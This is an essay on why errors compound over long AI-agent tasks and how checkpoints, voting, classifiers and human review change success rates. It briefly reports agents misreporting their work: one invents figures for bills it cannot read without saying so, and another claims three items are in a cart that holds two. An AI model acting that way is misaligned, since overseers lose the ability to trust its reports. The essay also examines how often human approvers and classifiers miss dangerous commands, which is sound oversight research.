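A step success rate measures how well an agent does a step after somebody has decided what the steps are, and deciding that is a large part of the work on a long task. If an evaluator divides a task into 50 parts, prepares each one and gives it to the agent with clear instructions, the evaluator has done the planning. High scores on the parts then don't show whether the agent could have found those parts, put them in order and changed the order when something went wrong.

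Grading each step separately can miss why an agent failed. The agent looking for Alex Turner messaged the wrong colleague and spent 81 turns waiting. Someone grading any one of those turns might find nothing wrong with it, because waiting for a reply is reasonable after sending a message. The agent failed because it never went back to check whom it had asked. A list of the errand's five steps would not include that check, because it becomes necessary only after a mistake.

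The same is true of debugging a complex system, METR's example of a long task. An agent could be excellent at every separate fix and still keep repeating earlier attempts because it lost track of what it had already tried. Such an agent lacks something that debugging requires, and its low score on the whole task correctly reflects that. It would be too generous to say that it can debug but suffers from compounding errors.

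Evaluators can test for such a lack by comparing an agent's score on the whole task with the score expected from its results on the parts. If an agent gets 99% of steps right when it attempts them separately, the product rule gives it about a 60% chance of completing a task with 50 steps. The chance of it failing 20 runs out of 20 would then be less than one in 100 million, so if that happens, something is almost certainly going wrong in the whole task that didn't go wrong in the parts tested separately. The agent may lose track of the plan or fail to notice its earlier mistakes, or its error rate may rise once those mistakes are in its context. The evaluator may also have left a hard step out of the list. Without separate scores on the parts, the same 20 failures would be consistent with an agent that plans perfectly and makes an error at 4% of steps.

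A low score on a long task, combined with high scores on its parts, is good evidence that the agent is missing an ability. How much safety this provides depends on who might use the agent. An expert can supply what the agent lacks, because they already have a plan and can recognize mistakes. The untrained person in Goemans and colleagues' scenario may be unable to do either. An agent that can't complete a long task on its own may be of little use to that person, however good it is at single steps, so failed autonomous runs deserve more weight as evidence of safety in that case.

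Google's report contains some evidence that the user's training matters, though it comes from tests of advice rather than of agents working alone. Outside experts who examined Gemini 3 Pro for chemical and biological risks found that it might save technically trained users time. It gave less trained users minimal help and was sometimes worse than no help, which the experts attributed to answers that lacked detail and contained little new information.

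## Why does checking intermediate steps break the multiplication?

The product rule predicts failure on long tasks because an error made anywhere stays in the work until the end. At a checkpoint, someone inspects the work so far and, if it is wrong, corrects it or sends it back before the agent continues. An error caught there requires one repair instead of causing the whole run to fail.

Working alone, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time averages 2.5 errors per run on a 50-step task and completes only 7.7% of runs without an error. If a person checks every step and corrects every error, the agent still averages 2.5 errors per run, but every run succeeds. The person does about a twentieth of the steps, plus the checking.

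### Checkers who miss some errors

The detection rate, d, is the share of wrong steps that a checker notices and puts right. A step stays wrong only if the agent gets it wrong, which has chance 1 − p, and the checker misses it, which has chance 1 − d. The chance that all n steps end up right is therefore

success = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d))^n.

| Detection rate (d) | Errors left per step | Success on 50 steps | Success on 500 steps | Length at which success falls below 50% |
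|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 7.7% | almost 0% | 14 steps |
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 28% | almost 0% | 28 steps |
| 0.9 | 0.5% | 78% | 8% | 139 steps |
| 0.99 | 0.05% | 97.5% | 78% | 1,386 steps |

Imperfect checking lowers the error rate, but the per-step success rates still multiply, so success still falls as tasks get longer. With a checker who catches nine errors in ten, the agent can take on tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate. It completes 8% of 500-step tasks, about the same share as it completed of 50-step tasks alone. To keep success at 90%, the checker has to catch about 96% of errors on a 50-step task and 99.6% on a 500-step one.

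A second checker can help a lot. According to *Odds Law*, one check multiplies the odds that a step is right by at most the checker's rate of accepting right steps divided by its rate of accepting wrong ones. In the example, the odds start at 19 to 1. A checker that accepts every right step and one in ten wrong steps raises them to 190 to 1, and a second, equally good checker could raise them to 1,900 to 1. Success on 50 steps would then be about 97%.

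That requires the two checkers to miss different errors. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) analyses checkers that miss some of the same errors, as can happen when the same model checks repeatedly. If the second checker accepts every error that the first one missed, the odds stay at 190 to 1, and adding more checkers of the same kind won't change them.

### How often to check

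Now suppose that the checks are perfect, but the person looks at the work only after every m steps. If the latest stretch contains an error, the agent goes back to the last checkpoint and redoes the stretch. A stretch of m steps is right with chance p to the power m, so it takes 1/p^m attempts on average. Each attempt takes m steps, and the task has n/m stretches, so the expected number of step attempts is

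(n/m) × m × (1/p^m) = n/p^m.

Each attempt at a stretch ends with one check, so the expected number of checks is (n/m)/p^m. The table gives both for the 50-step task. The last two columns add the work of checking to the work of the steps.

| Steps between checks (m) | Chance that a stretch is right | Step attempts | Checks | Total if a check costs as much as 1 step | Total if a check costs as much as 10 steps |
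|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (only at the end) | 7.7% | 650 | 13 | 663 | 780 |
| 25 | 27.7% | 180 | 7 | 187 | 252 |
| 10 | 59.9% | 84 | 8 | 92 | 167 |
| 5 | 77.4% | 65 | 13 | 78 | 194 |
| 1 | 95% | 53 | 53 | 105 | 579 |

If a person checks only at the end, the agent has to run the whole task 13 times on average. Checking every ten steps cuts the agent's work to about an eighth of that. It also reduces the number of checks from 13 to about 8, because the person no longer has to inspect a dozen finished but faulty runs.

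The exponent in the formula is now m, the number of steps between checks, instead of n, the number of steps in the task, so errors compound only within each stretch between checks. If the task grows from 50 steps to 100, an agent checked every ten steps needs twice as many attempts, 167 instead of 84, while one checked only at the end needs about 17,000 instead of 650.

The economist Herbert Simon made the same point in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) with a parable about two watchmakers. Tempus and Hora both make watches of 1,000 parts and are often interrupted by the phone. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts, so he loses only the one he is working on. Simon calculated that with a 1% chance of interruption at each part, Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora. Reading questions from MIT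 credit the computer scientist Nancy Lynch with spotting an error that doubled the answer, so the correct ratio is about 2,000. An agent can be worse off than Tempus, because he knows at once that his watch has fallen apart, while an agent that goes wrong at step 3 may carry on to step 50.

The best distance between checks depends on what a check costs. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, give the total cost as (n/m)(m + c)/p^m, where c is the cost of one check measured in steps, and show that it is lowest at

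m = ½(√(c² + 4c/β) − c), with β = −ln(p).

For the agent in the example, that means checking about every four steps if a check takes as much work as one step, and about every ten steps if it takes as much work as ten.

They tested the formula on GPT-6 Astra, using chains of 16 calculations in which each result fed into the next. The model got about 4.9% of steps wrong, close to the 5% in the example, and completed 51 of 100 chains when nobody checked its work. When a program checked every step, every fourth step or only the end, each stretch between checks took an average of 1.05, 1.21 or 2.08 attempts, respectively. The formula had predicted 1.05, 1.22 and 2.23. On another 100 chains, with a check every four steps, only one chain ended with a wrong answer, and each chain used the equivalent of about 25 model calls on average instead of 16. Checking was unusually easy here because the four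 calculations in each stretch could be combined into one beforehand. The formula's predictions were close even though it assumes a constant error rate, and the actual rate varied sharply from one point in a chain to another.

People can do better than the formula predicts if they find where a stretch of steps went wrong. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), Zhou, Roy and colleagues watched eight people supervise agents on jobs such as booking travel and editing images. Most looked at the final result first. If it was wrong, they read the steps from the beginning until they found the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and had it redo everything from there. This kept the correct steps before the error, which the formula counts as lost.

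This saves a surprising amount of work. Each step is the first wrong one (1 − p)/p times on average, and an error at step j of a stretch means redoing the m − j + 1 steps from there to the end. Adding these up, the expected number of step attempts for a stretch is

m + ((1 − p)/p) × m(m + 1)/2.

For the 50-step task with a single check at the end, that comes to 117 attempts instead of 650. The work now grows with the square of the distance between checks instead of exponentially, but the person has to read about 34 steps on average to find the errors.

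### What checking requires

All of this assumes that the checker can detect a wrong step, that checking a step takes less effort than doing it, that the agent can undo its mistakes, and that a second attempt's chance of success is independent of the first attempt's failure.

Some steps have no clear right answer. In Zhou and colleagues' study, one agent chose a hotel that cost slightly more but had better transport links, and people could not decide whether that was an error. In a cooking game, three people saw that the result was wrong but never found the first mistake, because they had expected the agent to correct it later. Errors that the checker can't see limit the detection rate. If the checker can't see one error in five, the agent in the example can complete at most 60.5% of its 50-step tasks, however carefully the person checks.

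Extra retries don't raise that ceiling. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that allowing more attempts makes the agent less likely to run out of them but doesn't change how reliable the accepted steps are. A very good checker, however, can make up for an agent that often fails. In the paper's hypothetical example, an agent has half its attempts rejected at each of 100 steps and gets up to 12 attempts per step. If at most one accepted step in 5,000 is wrong, the agent completes the task more than 95% of the time, with fewer than 200 attempts in all.

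Some kinds of work take much less effort to check than others. *LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026) gives examples of easy checks: running code, passing a proof to a proof-checking program, or clicking a link to see whether the page exists. For other work, the only way to check a step may be to do it again. One of Zhou and colleagues' participants said that if checking every step was necessary, "I'd rather do it myself".

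Whether the person saves time also depends on whether one check can cover several steps. The eight checks in the table take little time if the person can judge ten steps at a glance, for instance by comparing a total with a bank statement. If the person has to go through all ten steps each time, the eight checks mean inspecting 84 steps. Doing the task by hand takes 50 steps, so checking this way saves time only if inspecting a step takes less than 60% as long as doing it. Checking after every step is then better, because the person inspects only 53 steps. Zhao and colleagues' formula also gives one step as the best distance between checks when the time a check takes is proportional to the number of steps it covers.

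The harness can always cut the agent's context back to an earlier checkpoint. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that, by contrast, the agent can only partly reverse changes to the outside world. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 tools that agents use into five classes, with higher classes for mistakes that are harder to undo. Their draft labels put 62% of the tools in the lowest class, which covers read-only actions, and 21% in the highest, which includes anything sent to outsiders. More than half of the tools outside the lowest class are therefore in the highest. These shares are rough. When one of the two researchers rated 148 of the tools again, with an AI proposing most of the ratings, only half matched the draft, and most of the others moved to a higher class.

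According to Waghmare and Sufi, a change can be undone exactly only if there is a full record of the earlier state and the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Even then, restoring an old copy of a file can wipe out what a colleague has added since. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, found a rollback mechanism of any sort in only 27 of 435 works.

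If a person inspects irreversible steps only afterwards, the product rule still applies to those steps. Suppose ten of the 50 steps can't be undone. The chance of success can't exceed 0.95 to the power 10, or about 60%, even with perfect checks and unlimited retries on the other 40. The remedy is to put the checkpoint before the action, for example by having the person read an email before the agent sends it. Earlier errors matter too, because if the email is the last step in a stretch of ten, there is a 37% chance that at least one of the previous nine has gone wrong.

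### When a second attempt fails like the first

The formula n/p^m assumes that retries are independent and have the same chance of success. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, argues that a failed attempt left in the context makes the next attempt worse. The coding agent Verdent solved 76.1% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, on the first attempt and 81.2% within three consecutive attempts. If the attempts were independent and every problem equally hard, three attempts would have solved 98.6%. Yang's model of this effect matches the 81.2% only because Yang used that figure to set the retry success rate.

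Two other agents in Yang's paper started every retry from scratch, and they fell even further short of the success rate that would be expected if attempts were independent. One solved 33.2% of problems on the first attempt and 49.5% within five, compared with an expected 86.7%. Contaminated context can't explain this gap. As in METR's repeated runs, the agents probably found some problems much harder than others, which could also account for most of Verdent's shortfall.

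The experiment by Sinha and colleagues is better evidence that removing errors helps later steps, at least in models prone to self-conditioning. Suppose the accuracy of the agent in the example drops from 95% to 80% per step after its first error. It would then make about seven errors in an unchecked run instead of 2.5. A person who corrects each error as it happens, and replaces the wrong answer in the context, keeps the agent at 95% and so has fewer errors to correct later. Thinking models, which did not show the effect, would gain less.

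Retrying doesn't help with a step that the agent always gets wrong. When Liu and colleagues gave models 32 attempts at each of a set of arithmetic problems, some problems remained unsolved. Suppose the agent in the example has a 95% chance at 49 of the steps and no chance at the other one. Checks will show the person where the agent is stuck, but the agent can't finish unless the person does that step. If the person does it and checks all the others, the agent needs about 52 attempts for the remaining 49 steps and the task always succeeds.

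A few rejections in a row are usually enough to identify a step that the agent can't do. An agent with a 95% chance of success on each try would fail three times in a row only once in 8,000 cases. After the third failure, the person should therefore stop asking for retries and either do the step or give the agent whatever it lacks.

Some systems use voting instead of a person, and they depend even more on each new attempt having a fresh chance of being right. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues had a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call proposed a single move, and the system accepted a move once it was three votes ahead of any other. With an error rate on the order of one in 1,000, a single unchecked run would almost never have succeeded, but the system made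 no mistakes. Voting worked without outside knowledge of the right answer because the errors were scattered. In two trial runs over the same 10,000 moves, no move was wrong both times. Even so, one move in the full run took 18 rounds of voting. Voting would have failed if the errors had been consistent, as they were in Checkers Jumping.

### False alarms

A checker can also reject steps that were right. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, includes this in a formula for the success rate of a checked step:

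p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr.

c is the share of wrong steps that the checker flags, and r is the share of those flagged wrong steps that it repairs, so cr is the detection rate d. f is the share of correct steps that the checker flags, and b is the share of these false alarms in which the "correction" spoils the step. Checking helps only if it removes more errors, (1 − p)cr, than it adds, pfb.

A checker that repairs 90% of wrong steps but spoils 5% of right ones lowers the step success rate from 95% to 94.75%, and success on the 50-step task from 7.7% to 6.7%. The agent gets 19 steps right for every one it gets wrong, so the checker has 19 chances to spoil a right step for each chance to repair a wrong one. With the same repair rate, success on the task would be 78% if the checker spoiled no right steps and 48% if it spoiled 1% of them.

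The more accurate the agent, the fewer such mistakes this checker can make before it does more harm than good. If the agent gets 95% of steps right, the checker can spoil at most 4.7% of those right steps. At 99%, the limit is 0.9%. Dastidar, whose company sells the agent he tested, saw no false alarms among 357 correct spreadsheets, so some checkers rarely interfere with good work.

False alarms do much less damage if the checker sends a flagged step back to the agent instead of overwriting it. In Zhao and colleagues' analysis, the agent keeps trying until the checker accepts a step, and the share of accepted steps that are wrong is

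(1 − p)(1 − d) / ((1 − p)(1 − d) + p(1 − f)).

If the checker catches 90% of wrong steps and rejects 5% of right ones, about 0.55% of the steps it accepts are wrong. The agent then completes 76% of its 50-step tasks, compared with 77% if the checker rejected no right steps, and needs about 55 step attempts per task instead of 52. When the checker rejects a right step, the agent has to repeat it and will probably get it right again. But if the checker is firmly mistaken about a step's correct answer, it will reject every right attempt, and the agent can only get past by making an error that the checker accepts.

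## How much does checking help in practice, and when does it fail?

Meyerson and colleagues' voting system solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle without a mistake and with no people involved. That run is the clearest demonstration that checking can stop errors from compounding.

### Voting on a million moves

Meyerson and colleagues made a separate call to the model for each vote on each move. The prompt gave the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model replied with its next move and the resulting position. The next prompt included the winning move and position but nothing else from earlier replies, so a confused reply could affect later moves only if it won the vote.

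Before counting votes, the system discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. The model tended to write long replies when its reasoning had become confused, and roughly one in ten replies over about 700 tokens was wrong. Long replies were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but they made several wrong votes on the same move more likely. If errors had been random, the first two votes should have both been wrong on at most one or two moves in the whole run. This happened much more often when the researchers kept long replies and repaired badly formatted ones.

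Longer tasks need few extra votes, because the required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. If an agent gets 95% of steps right, then to have a 90% chance of finishing, it needs the winning answer to lead by four votes on a task with 1,000 steps, six on one with a million and eight on one with a billion. This assumes that errors are independent and that the right answer is always more likely than any wrong one. The second assumption did not hold for some moves in Checkers Jumping.

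Tower of Hanoi is a favourable case for other reasons too. Each move has one right answer, so the system can compare votes by checking whether they match exactly. The current position contains everything the model needs to know about the past. The researchers also knew the right answers, so they could measure error rates on sample moves before choosing a model and a number of votes. Most importantly, they supplied the strategy and the division into steps, and they say that how to find a good division automatically is an open question. An agent debugging a program has to find its own steps, and exact matching may not work because two good fixes can use completely different code.

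### What help adds during a run

When a person helps an agent, the results vary far more. *Magentic-UI* (Microsoft, 2025) tested an agent built on GPT-4o on 162 questions from GAIA, the test of general assistants. A second language model played the user, who could comment on the agent's plan and answer its requests for help. *HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also simulated the person, on 397 tasks that included customer service, research and coding. In *ProSoftArena* (2026), a person could take over from the agent at any time while it worked in a code editor. *RealCLI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 recent models 101 command-line tasks, once with full instructions at the start and once with a scripted user who revealed, corrected and changed the requirements along the way.

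| Agent and task | Helper | Success alone | Success with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GAIA questions | Simulated user running on a stronger model | 30.3% | 42.6% |
| GPT-4o, GAIA questions | Simulated user with a human-written plan | 30.3% | 51.9% |
| GPT-4.1, coding | Simulated partner | 39.1% | 52.2% |
| GPT-4.1, research | Simulated partner | 13.3% | 66.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, coding | Simulated partner | 1.7% | 1.7% |
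| Qwen2.5-VL, code editor (harder tasks) | Person who can take over | 6.7% | 66.7% |
| Eleven models, command line | Scripted user | 47.4% | 46.8% |

Not all of these gains come from catching errors. In 18% of tasks in the Magentic-UI trial, the agent gave no answer and the simulated user with the plan answered instead, and the plan often contained the right answer. The agent asked this user for help in only 10% of tasks. In the code editor, the person who took over did some of the work, so we can't tell from the jump from 6.7% to 66.7% how much the agent contributed.

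The trial by Wu and colleagues gives a cleaner comparison in one respect, because when GPT-4.1 was the agent, it also played the person helping, so the helper was no more capable than the agent. The gain must have come from what the simulated person knew or from a second look at the work. The agent still has to be able to fix the errors a checker points out. Averaged over six areas of work, help from the simulated person rescued 28.1% of the tasks that GPT-4.1 had failed alone, but only 0.5% of those that Llama-3.1-8B had failed.

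More help did not improve results on every task. When the simulated person volunteered information instead of waiting to be asked, GPT-4.1 completed 27 coding and research tasks that it had failed when the person waited, but it failed 13 that it had completed under that condition.

Liu and colleagues' scripted user made no difference on average when the models ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Between the two versions of the test, 17.9% of runs changed from failure to success and 18.5% changed from success to failure. Liu and colleagues conclude that users help some runs and harm others, but chance could explain much of this. If every run had a 47% chance of success in both versions, about 25% of runs would change in each direction by chance alone.

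Their closer analysis gives better evidence that feedback can do harm. The models passed 98.8% of the checks on whether they handled a series of changed requirements, but only 54.4% of the checks on whether they still respected earlier constraints. A correction can therefore fix one step and spoil another. The user also gave instructions a bit at a time, so the trial measures how well agents work with a changeable user more than how well checking works.

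In *UpBench* (2025), experts gave agents one round of feedback on their failed attempts at freelance jobs, and the agents then succeeded at 18% to 23% of those jobs. They might have succeeded at some of them on a second attempt without the feedback.

Human help can save a lot of time when a single step blocks the agent. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) describes a data analysis task where an agent called Manus got stuck looking for the right files. Once a person found them, the agent did the rest correctly, and the analysis took 68.7% less time than a person working alone took. This is only one example, but it fits the case of an agent that is good at every step except one.

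In the same research, people who used AI for one step worked 24.3% faster than people without AI, while people who handed over the whole task worked 17.7% slower, partly because they spent so long checking and debugging. Those who handed over the whole task also tended to know less about the work, so the way they used AI may not explain the whole difference.

Help also has to arrive in time. In *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026), an agent in a crafting game asked an expert for help after a set number of failures. On the complex task of making a stone pickaxe, waiting for three failures instead of one cut the expert's share of the work from nearly 30% to 10%, but waiting for more than three sharply lowered the success rate. On the simpler task of making a wooden sword, the agent could fail five times before the delay mattered.

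Agents often don't ask for help when they need it. In the code editor trial, letting agents ask for help added little because they seldom did. Claude Code may be better at this. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that it may not always have asked at the right moments.

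### How many errors people catch

People who check an agent's commands can miss most of the dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment with an agent that asked them to approve its commands. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

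If a checker caught 13.6% of ordinary errors, the agent that gets 95% of steps right would complete 11% of its 50-step tasks, only slightly more than the 7.7% it completes when nobody checks. But the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than people usually are. Anthropic also published the result to support a product change that replaces most approval requests with a classifier, a program that screens each command.

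The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Having a person check each command as well would have raised that only to 89.6%, because people caught just six of the 116 commands the classifier missed. If people's catches had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of them.

Real users of Claude Code approve 97% of such requests. Together with the drop during long sessions, this suggests that many people approve requests out of habit, though the 97% figure alone doesn't prove carelessness because most commands are harmless. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment.

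People do better when they have several minutes to judge a single result. In the second study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company looked at tasks an agent had finished and judged whether its answers were right. They recognized 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's actions, 52% when shown a summary with links to evidence, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

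The third study compared an improved version of the list with the agent's ordinary record of its work. Participants recognized wrong answers faster with the improved list, but averages reported by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues imply that they caught 13 out of 24 with either display. When they missed an error, their average confidence that the answer was right rose from 3.6 on a seven-point scale with the ordinary record to 4.8 with the improved list. The list put a tick beside each requirement the agent claimed to have met, even if the claim was false, which may have reassured people.

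Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. They also tended to check whatever was easiest, such as the arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere. This may be why the flowchart did worst. It clearly showed a sensible plan, but the errors were in how the agent carried it out.

In everyday use, many people don't check each step. Anthropic's study of autonomy found that new Claude Code users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is everything the agent does between two messages from the user.) Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users still supervise the agent but step in only when something needs attention.

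That is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't show what share of errors people catch. Someone who reviews each command before it runs can reject a bad one, so they have less need to interrupt. Users supplied missing technical context or a correction in only 32% of interruptions. In many of the others, they interrupted because they thought the agent was too slow, they already had enough help, or they wanted to do the next step themselves.

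### Can a novice be a useful checker?

People's ability to check an agent's work also matters for misuse, because developers sometimes cite failed runs as evidence that an agent is harmless. Because errors compound, a person who catches only half of them more than triples the running example's success rate on 50-step tasks. But a novice may not be able to recognize a wrong step at all, in which case the agent is hardly more useful than it is alone.

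Anthropic has the most data on how expertise affects work with agents, though the data comes from coding rather than a dangerous field. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and rate how much the user seemed to know about the task. The model also judged whether each session had succeeded, with evidence such as passing tests. Novices succeeded in 15% of sessions, while users rated intermediate or higher succeeded in 28% to 33%. In sessions where something had gone wrong, experts succeeded 15% of the time and novices 4%, and novices gave up far more often.

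These figures support the view that novices are worse at rescuing an agent, but they also show that a person doesn't need to be an expert, since most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate. The comparison is partly circular because the model rated users' expertise by what they asked the agent to verify and by whether they corrected the agent or the agent corrected them. People who checked well were more likely to be rated as experts. Anthropic compared sessions with similar tasks and users, but this doesn't remove the circularity.

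*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) made a controlled comparison between novices who could use language models and novices who had only the internet, on computer-based tasks involving biology that could be misused. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On many of the tests, novices with the models did about as well as the models alone, or better, so their lack of training didn't prevent them from getting useful answers.

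Both sides can find support in this result. The novices became more than three times as accurate, but they were still wrong more than four times out of five. If someone had to get three such tasks right in a row, and each was independent, the chance of success would rise from about one in 8,000 to about one in 200. That is roughly a 40-fold increase in risk, but failure would still be by far the most likely outcome. The experiment measured accuracy on computer-based tasks, so it can't show whether novices knew which answers were wrong, or how they would do at physical work.

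A novice can have another model check the agent's work, so the novice's own ability to spot errors doesn't limit how much checking can help. In the Magentic-UI trial, a stronger language model with no special information about the task played the user and raised the success rate from 30.3% to 42.6%. A person with no expertise could run the same model. However, the second model may miss some of the same errors as the first, and a stronger one may not be available.

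How much checking helps depends largely on how obvious a failure is. Anyone can see that a program has crashed or a password has been rejected, but an untrained person is much less likely to notice a plausible wrong answer. This may be why the outside experts who examined Gemini 3 Pro thought it offered so little to less trained users in chemistry and biology. A novice's lack of judgment is therefore better protection against misuse in fields where mistakes stay hidden and no software can find them.

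### Errors that step-by-step checks miss

Some errors are hard to see at the step where they occur. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* describes an agent that had to copy figures from pictures of bills into a spreadsheet. It couldn't read the pictures, so it made up plausible numbers and didn't mention this in its reasoning. A person who looked only at the spreadsheet would find nothing obviously wrong. Someone would discover the error later, when they compared the figures with the bills or tried to pay them.

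Checking the agent's own account can fail in the same way. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a participant believed their agent's report that it had put three items in a restaurant's online cart, but the cart held only two. In their command-line trial, Liu and colleagues looked at cases where an agent's finished work broke a constraint that the user had stated. In 53.3% of the cases where they had also scored the agent's messages, the messages passed every check, so a supervisor who read only the conversation would have had no reason to object.

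Other errors cause damage before anyone can correct them. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public interface for developers are irreversible, such as emailing a customer. If every action were equally likely to be irreversible, 55% of runs with 100 actions would include at least one. The usual remedy is to ask a person for approval first, but in Anthropic's experiment with the planted command, most people approved the dangerous command, and people became less careful as the requests piled up. If the agent asked only before irreversible actions, a person would see about one request for every 125 actions. People might read those more carefully, although the experiment didn't test this.

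Even a perfect check of every step can miss an error in the plan. The strategy in Meyerson and colleagues' prompts works only for an even number of disks. With 19 disks instead of 20, the model could follow the strategy exactly, with every move legal and every vote unanimous, and the tower would still end up on the wrong peg.

Agents make the same kind of error in ordinary tasks when they don't state their assumptions. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked participants to use an agent to find out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. Only two of the 12 participants noticed, one because they happened to be watching at the right moment and the other because the agent had asked them about it. The later steps could all be correct given the assumption, so checking them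 would not have exposed it.

People seem to review plans more carefully than single commands. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of its requests to run a command. Some of those rejections are probably changes of mind rather than corrections, but the difference suggests that reviewing a plan is a better use of people's attention than approving a long series of requests.

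A bad plan discovered halfway through a task is harder to fix. *DeskCraft* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2.6 on professional desktop work with a user who could intervene. Both models did best when the user asked for a specific correction, worse when an interruption forced them to change the plan, and worst when the instructions left something out and they needed to ask about it. In the last case, they usually guessed instead and based the rest of the work on the guess.
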